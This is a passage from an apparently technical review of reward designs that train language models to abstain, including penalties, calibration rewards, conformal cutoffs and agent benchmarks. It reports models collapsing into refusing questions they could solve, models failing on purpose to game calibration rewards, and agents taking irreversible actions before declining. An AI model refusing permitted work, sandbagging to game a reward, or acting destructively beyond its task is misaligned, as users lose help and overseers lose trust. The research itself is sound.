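Suppose a GRPO group consists of two answers to the same question, one wrong and one "I don't know". Under a pass/fail reward, both score the same, so training reinforces neither. With the penalty for wrong answers, the abstention scores above the group's average and becomes more frequent. In a group of abstentions and right answers, the abstentions score below average and become rarer.

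The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model on CRAG, where it could consult retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Pass/fail | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Wrong-answer penalty of 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Pass/fail training gave the highest accuracy but nearly eliminated abstention. The penalty halved wrong answers while keeping accuracy well above that of the untrained model. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the penalty abstained 84.5% of the time, while the pass/fail model was wrong nearly every time.

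The penalty reduced accuracy more when the models had no documents to consult. Averaged over four question sets, the 7-billion-parameter model got 22.7% right before training, 28.6% after pass/fail training and 18.6% after training with the penalty. Its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstention. A reward of −0.5 led to more wrong answers on CRAG (26.9%), and a reward of 0.5 led to more abstention (33.7%). They judged 0 best, but their measure was right answers minus wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as 0 and so favours that choice.

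*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the same reward on two smaller models, Granite with 2 billion parameters and Qwen with 4 billion. The models answered medical questions with four options plus "I don't know". A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining r, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence was above (1 + r)/2.

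| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Granite: right, wrong, no answer | Qwen: right, wrong, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1%, 50.8%, 0% | 60.6%, 39.3%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4%, 46.4%, 7.0% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0%, 6.0%, 78.0% | 55.7%, 27.0%, 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48.0%, 10.3%, 41.0% |

In the first row, a blind guess among four options breaks even, so it makes sense that neither model abstained. Qwen then gradually became more cautious, while Granite went from 7% abstention to 78% in one step and never answered at a reward of 0.3.

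Granite probably could have earned more reward by answering some questions than by never answering. When abstaining earned 0, it answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right. Such answers earn about 0.43 on average, more than the 0.3 for abstaining. Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for abstention reduce errors without severely harming accuracy, which fits the Qwen results much better than the Granite results. They tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

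On open-ended mathematics, Granite had the opposite problem. Before training it abstained only 0.03% of the time, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and the trained model never abstained. To fix this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on answers, a random 30% of which were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, wrong answers had fallen from 54% to 26% and right answers from 46% to 35%.

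### Collapse into abstention

Granite's silence is an example of what Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call the "abstention trap". They trained models with the same 1, 0 and −1 rewards on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, and found that most of the groups of answers that taught the models about abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, an abstention scores above average whenever it earns more than a wrong answer, whatever the exact rewards.

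Those groups are especially common early in training, before the model has learned to find the right answers, so abstention grows quickly and displaces attempts that might have succeeded. In the worst case, with batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Every answer then earned the same reward, and learning stopped.

Many training methods include a penalty for leaving a reference policy, but this may not keep a model from getting stuck almost never answering. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that first chooses whether to answer, and does so with probability s. The pull of the reward on that choice and the pull back towards the reference policy both contain the factor s(1 − s). Both pulls therefore vanish as s approaches 0, and the model stays close to silence for a very long time.

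Che and colleagues find that this collapse also requires that answering everything loses points on average and that the questions share parameters, so that caution learned on hard questions spreads to easy ones. A developer may not notice the problem, because the average reward rises towards 0 as the model stops answering, which looks like improvement. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rule took only ten training steps to make the model stop answering questions it could still solve.

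They also found that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty's size, because it divides each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group of eight has one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's score is +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. A penalty of 9 is meant to set the confidence threshold for answering at 90%, but the threshold falls to 50% once answers become rare.

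Gao and colleagues' remedy is to make the reward depend on the group. If any answer in the group is right, right answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use this reward and half use a pass/fail reward, which keeps the model attempting answers. In the second stage, all questions use the group-dependent reward. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter model on NaturalQuestions.

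| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Pass/fail | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Wrong-answer penalty of 1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Two stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

The two-stage method recovers some of the accuracy the penalty lost. Part of the gain comes from answering more often, since the group-dependent reward penalizes abstaining on any question the model gets right at least once in the group. The two-stage model was right on 72% of the questions it answered, compared with 75% for the model trained with the penalty.

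When the first stage used only the pass/fail reward, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore the behavior because there were no abstentions left to reward. So a developer who wants the model itself to abstain can't simply train for accuracy first and add the penalty later.

### When certain failure earns the most

Training a model to state its confidence can cause a more extreme collapse. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared many rewards of this kind in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Two of them, the Brier score (the squared error of the confidence) and the logarithmic score, scored only the stated confidence and gave nothing for a right answer. On four sets of questions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on either score alone was right at most 0.03% of the time. The same model trained on correctness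 was right on 21% to 95% of questions, depending on the set and the difficulty.

The squared error shows why. A model that is right with probability p and honestly reports p earns, on average,

−p(1 − p)

This is at most 0, and the model can reach 0 only by being always right or always wrong. Being always wrong is far easier, since the model can write gibberish and state a confidence of 0. Because the score rewards predictability, a model that tries hard and is right 20% of the time gets −0.16 and would do better by failing on purpose.

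The expression is also minus the variance of a pass/fail reward. If the designer adds 1 for a right answer and gives the squared error a weight of k, the average becomes

p − kp(1 − p)

which is the variance penalty of weight k on a pass/fail reward. Tan and colleagues prove that this combination never makes deliberate failure worthwhile as long as k is at most 1, the same limit as for the variance penalty. At k = 2, a model does better by failing whenever it is less than 50% sure.

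Damani and colleagues had seen deliberate failure only in a toy task, but Tan and colleagues observed it on real questions. On one set, in which they had removed some of the necessary documents, accuracy at k = 2 was 53% on easy questions, 23% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones, while training on correctness gave 63%, 43% and 21%. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy at k = 2 fell almost to 0. On another it barely changed, so models don't always learn to fail deliberately. At k = 1, accuracy stayed within about two points of training on correctness everywhere.

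The failures therefore come from particular rewards and do not rule out training a model to judge itself. Che and colleagues recommend a compromise. They train the model to answer every question and state its confidence, using a reward that also depends on correctness, and apply the confidence threshold only at deployment. Because the model always has to answer during training, it cannot learn to stay silent.

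### Pass/fail training with a calibrated cutoff

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) goes further and keeps caution out of training altogether. Its method, Tail-CRC, is for models that must answer within a fixed limit on tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens and no intervention, two Qwen models ran out before answering on 88% to 99% of mathematics problems. Forcing the 8-billion-parameter model to stop thinking and answer raised its right answers from 7.6% to 28.6% on the DAPO problem set, but it also raised wrong answers from 0.4% to 10.6%.

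Tail-CRC starts with ordinary pass/fail training under the token budget, where an unfinished answer counts as a failure. Chen and Li trained the model on 400 problems for 50 updates, then froze it.

Next, the method scores how uncertain each answer looks. It computes each token's surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and averages the most surprising tenth of the tokens written after the model stops thinking. This average is CVaR at level 0.1 if high surprise counts as bad, so the method does use a risk measure, but it applies it to the tokens of an answer and not to the reward.

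Chen and Li average the surprise over an answer's tokens because the total grows with length, which makes a long right answer look worse than a short wrong one. Scoring only the final result can also mislead, because a wrong integer may be a single token to which the model gives high probability. Averaging over all the answer's tokens worked about as well as averaging over the top tenth.

In the last step, the developer sets the cutoff. The model makes one attempt at each of, say, 300 problems with known answers, and the developer lists the wrong answers from least to most uncertain. To keep wrong submissions to at most 6.5% of all problems, the developer sets the cutoff at the uncertainty score of the 19th answer on the list (301 × 0.065, rounded down). At deployment, the system submits an answer only if its score is below the cutoff. No further attempts are necessary, and the developer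 can change the target by moving the cutoff.

The guarantee rests on a counting argument. If the new problem comes from the same population as the 300 calibration problems, it is equally likely to be any of the 301 problems in the combined set. Whatever their outcomes, at most 19 of the 301 can have wrong answers that would pass a cutoff set on the other 300. The chance that the new problem produces a wrong submission is therefore at most 19/301, or 6.3%.

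The general technique, conformal risk control, extends an older method for attaching error guarantees to predictions so that it covers other kinds of loss (*Conformal Risk Control*, 2022). Its key requirement is that the loss on each example never rises as the rule becomes stricter (*Conformal Policy Control*, 2026). A loss that counts wrong submissions meets this requirement, because withholding more answers can't create new errors.

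### The argument that penalties starve learning

Chen and Li's case against the penalty concerns a model that is still learning. Write λ for the size of the wrong-answer penalty (and not, as before, for the weight of a variance penalty). An attempt then beats submitting nothing only if its chance of success exceeds

λ/(1 + λ)

This break-even precision is 50% at λ = 1 and 20% at λ = 0.25. It is the usual confidence threshold, applied to the model's current skill. A model below break-even on a problem learns to stop attempting it, even if it would have learned the solution with practice. Under a token budget, the model doesn't have to say "I don't know", because running out of tokens also earns 0.

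When a group contains only wrong and unfinished attempts, a penalty for wrong attempts pushes the model towards not finishing, even though the group has no example of how to succeed. With a pass/fail reward, every attempt in that group earns 0, so the group doesn't change the model.

Chen and Li illustrate the danger with a simple model of learning. Let a be the probability that the model attempts a problem and q the probability that an attempt succeeds. They change over time as

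da/dt = a(1 − a)((1 + λ)q − λ)

dq/dt = κ(1 + λ)aq(1 − q)

where κ sets how fast solving improves relative to the change in attempts. While q is below break-even, a falls. Skill improves only through attempts, so q rises more slowly as a shrinks. What matters is whether q reaches break-even before the attempts die out.

With λ = 1 and κ = 0.5, a solver whose attempts are right 20% of the time recovers only if it starts by attempting more than 36% of problems. If it starts at 50%, both a and q eventually approach 1. If it starts at 25%, it eventually stops attempting problems and q stalls at about 31%. With a pass/fail reward, the solver always recovers. It also recovers at λ = 0.25, because its precision is already at the break-even level of 20%.

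The 36% figure depends heavily on κ, whose value Chen and Li chose for illustration. It would be 20% at κ = 1 and 59% at κ = 0.25. Their appendix also describes a learning model in which the chances of right, wrong and unfinished attempts all adjust freely, and in that model a penalty makes the chance of a right answer grow faster. Starvation is therefore possible but not inevitable, and the risk of it is a stronger argument against applying a penalty early than against applying one at all.

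The training runs fit the argument. On the DAPO problems, the model trained with a penalty of 1 failed to finish 58% of the time, compared with 36% for the model trained on pass/fail rewards. Its accuracy was also lower, at 29.4% compared with 41.4%.

### How the two approaches compare

Chen and Li tested the 8-billion-parameter model on DAPO problems, the kind it had trained on, and on Omni-MATH, a harder set it had not seen. They calibrated a separate cutoff for each version to make the comparison fair. The last two columns show right answers minus wrong ones at the 4K budget, after calibration to the 6.5% target.

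| Training reward | DAPO, right and wrong | Omni-MATH, right and wrong | DAPO, calibrated score | Omni-MATH, calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 41.4%, 18.9% | 29.3%, 30.3% | 26.8 | 10.8 |
| Penalty of 1 | 29.4%, 10.2% | 25.0%, 19.7% | 19.6 | 8.3 |
| Penalty of 1, with an option to abstain | 33.4%, 18.2% | 20.0%, 21.0% | 21.2 | 8.3 |
| Penalty of 0.25 | 33.8%, 15.6% | 23.0%, 29.0% | 21.8 | 7.0 |

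On Omni-MATH, the cutoff lowered the pass/fail model's wrong submissions from 30.3% to 5.8% and its right submissions from 29.3% to 16.7%. With a budget of about 8,000 tokens, wrong submissions fell from 41.8% to 6.5%.

Pass/fail training scored higher than penalty training in all twelve matched comparisons at the 4K budget, which covered three kinds of penalty training, two problem sets and two targets (6.5% and 10%). Its lead was 5.0 to 9.4 points on DAPO and 0.3 to 4.3 points on Omni-MATH, where the confidence intervals include zero in at least four of the six cases. Each penalty version also comes from a single training run.

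Two other results on Omni-MATH weaken the case for pass/fail training. At the larger budget, the model trained with a penalty of 1 kept 4 points more correct answers after calibration than the pass/fail model did. At the 4K budget, a model with no extra training, forced to answer and given the same kind of cutoff, scored only 0.17 points lower than the pass/fail model. On this unfamiliar set, nearly all the benefit came from the cutoff rather than the training.

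*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a second test of the same idea, on factual questions. It compares error rates only between methods that answer the same share of questions. Otherwise, a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy would look better than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, even though the second might do just as well on its most confident 5%.

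They first compared Wei and colleagues' penalty method with a filter that measured how much several of the untrained model's sampled answers disagreed in meaning, using three models and three question sets. The untrained model was wrong on 84.6% of the questions where the filter withheld an answer, compared with 84.3% for the penalty method. The penalty method had fewer errors only because its training also made the model better at answering, in all nine settings. This improvement is evidence against starvation as a general rule.

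Zhang and colleagues then trained for accuracy alone and added a filter, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The error rate among answered questions was 1.5 points lower on average than with Wei and colleagues' method, and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. It was 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other ways of training models to abstain. Accuracy training often weakened the model's signals of confidence, so the classifier needed refitting after training.

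Some evidence favors training. Moon cites Mohamadi and colleagues, who found that models trained separately for each penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. But a single model told the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. A developer who always faces the same high penalty may therefore do well to train for it. For most question answering, the external threshold seems the better default, mainly because the developer can adjust it without retraining, since its advantage in accuracy is small.

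### What the cutoff guarantees

Tail-CRC's guarantee holds however bad the solver is, but it requires correctly labeled calibration problems from the same population as the problems the solver faces in use. The developer must also fix the model and the score before seeing those labels. When Chen and Li applied a cutoff from DAPO to the smaller model's Omni-MATH answers, the cutoff let every valid answer through, and 9.8% of all problems ended in a wrong submission, against a target of 6.5%. Recalibrating on a few hundred Omni-MATH problems reduced this to 3.7%.

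The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets and new problems. In 28 of 36 calibrated tests, the actual rate of wrong submissions met the target.

Above all, the target limits wrong submissions as a share of all problems, not of submitted answers. On Omni-MATH at the 4K budget, 5.8% of all problems ended in a wrong submission, but the system submitted answers to only 22.5% of problems. About a quarter of the answers users saw were therefore wrong. Guaranteeing a low error rate among submitted answers is harder. With the test Chen and Li describe, a 10% limit requires at least 44 accepted calibration answers with no errors. On Omni-MATH, only 3 of 72 attempts to certify a limit succeeded, all at a limit of 30%.

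If the labels record how much damage each submission did, rather than only whether it was right, the cutoff can limit average damage. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the technique to CVaR, so a developer can also limit average damage in the worst cases. It also shows that building the calibration into training can work better than applying it only afterwards, which suggests that the two approaches can be combined.

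### Agents that act before they submit

A cutoff acts only on what the agent submits. If a coding agent's changes stay in a sandbox until someone accepts them, withholding a bad patch prevents the harm. A cutoff that caught nine in ten of Shortcut's failures would let through 7 failures per 100 attempts instead of 70. But if the agent deletes a live database while looking for a bug, withholding the patch doesn't restore the data.

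*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. A careful agent would check that the seat is available before cancelling. The benchmark pairs tasks that an agent should carry out with nearly identical ones that it should decline, and none of the 17 leading models tested has solved the problem. Some agents took irreversible actions and only then said that they were refusing. A cutoff on the final result would also let an agent take irreversible actions before it declined.

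The control can come earlier, while the agent is still working. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that giving agents an explicit option to quit during a task made them substantially safer, with little loss of helpfulness. *Conformal Policy Control* calibrates the agent's choice of actions instead of its final output, using data from a policy already known to be safe.

Controls on single actions weaken the guarantee, however. An agent stopped after cancelling the flight but before rebooking leaves the traveller worse off than if it had finished or never started. A stricter rule can therefore cause more harm, whereas the guarantee requires that the loss never rise as the rule gets stricter.

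The dispute over question answering can't settle what to do about such agents, because an unsubmitted answer leaves nothing to repair. A decisive experiment would train at least four versions of one model on paired tasks like those in *AgentAbstain*, in a sandbox that records every irreversible change and what repairing it would take.

| Version | Training reward | Control after training |
|---|---|---|
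| A | Pass/fail | Calibrated cutoff on the final result |
| B | Pass/fail | Calibrated check before each irreversible action |
| C | Wrong-answer penalty, with abstention worth 0 | Same check as B |
| D | Pass/fail minus a cost for damage during the attempt | Same check as B |

The experimenters would adjust the controls until all four versions completed the same share of the tasks that an agent should carry out. They would then compare total damage over all attempts, including those the controls stopped or withheld. If B did as little damage as C and D, caution could stay outside training. If D did clearly less, the model would have learned safer ways of working, which checking a finished plan cannot teach it. Comparing C with D matters too, because a wrong-answer penalty is the same for Careful's near misses as for Shortcut's destructive failures, whereas a damage penalty is not.

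Each version would need several training runs, since the differences between single runs in the question-answering experiments were often within the noise. The test should also include tasks unlike the calibration tasks. The guarantee behind the checks doesn't hold for those tasks, and only a test can show whether the caution that C and D learned still works on them.
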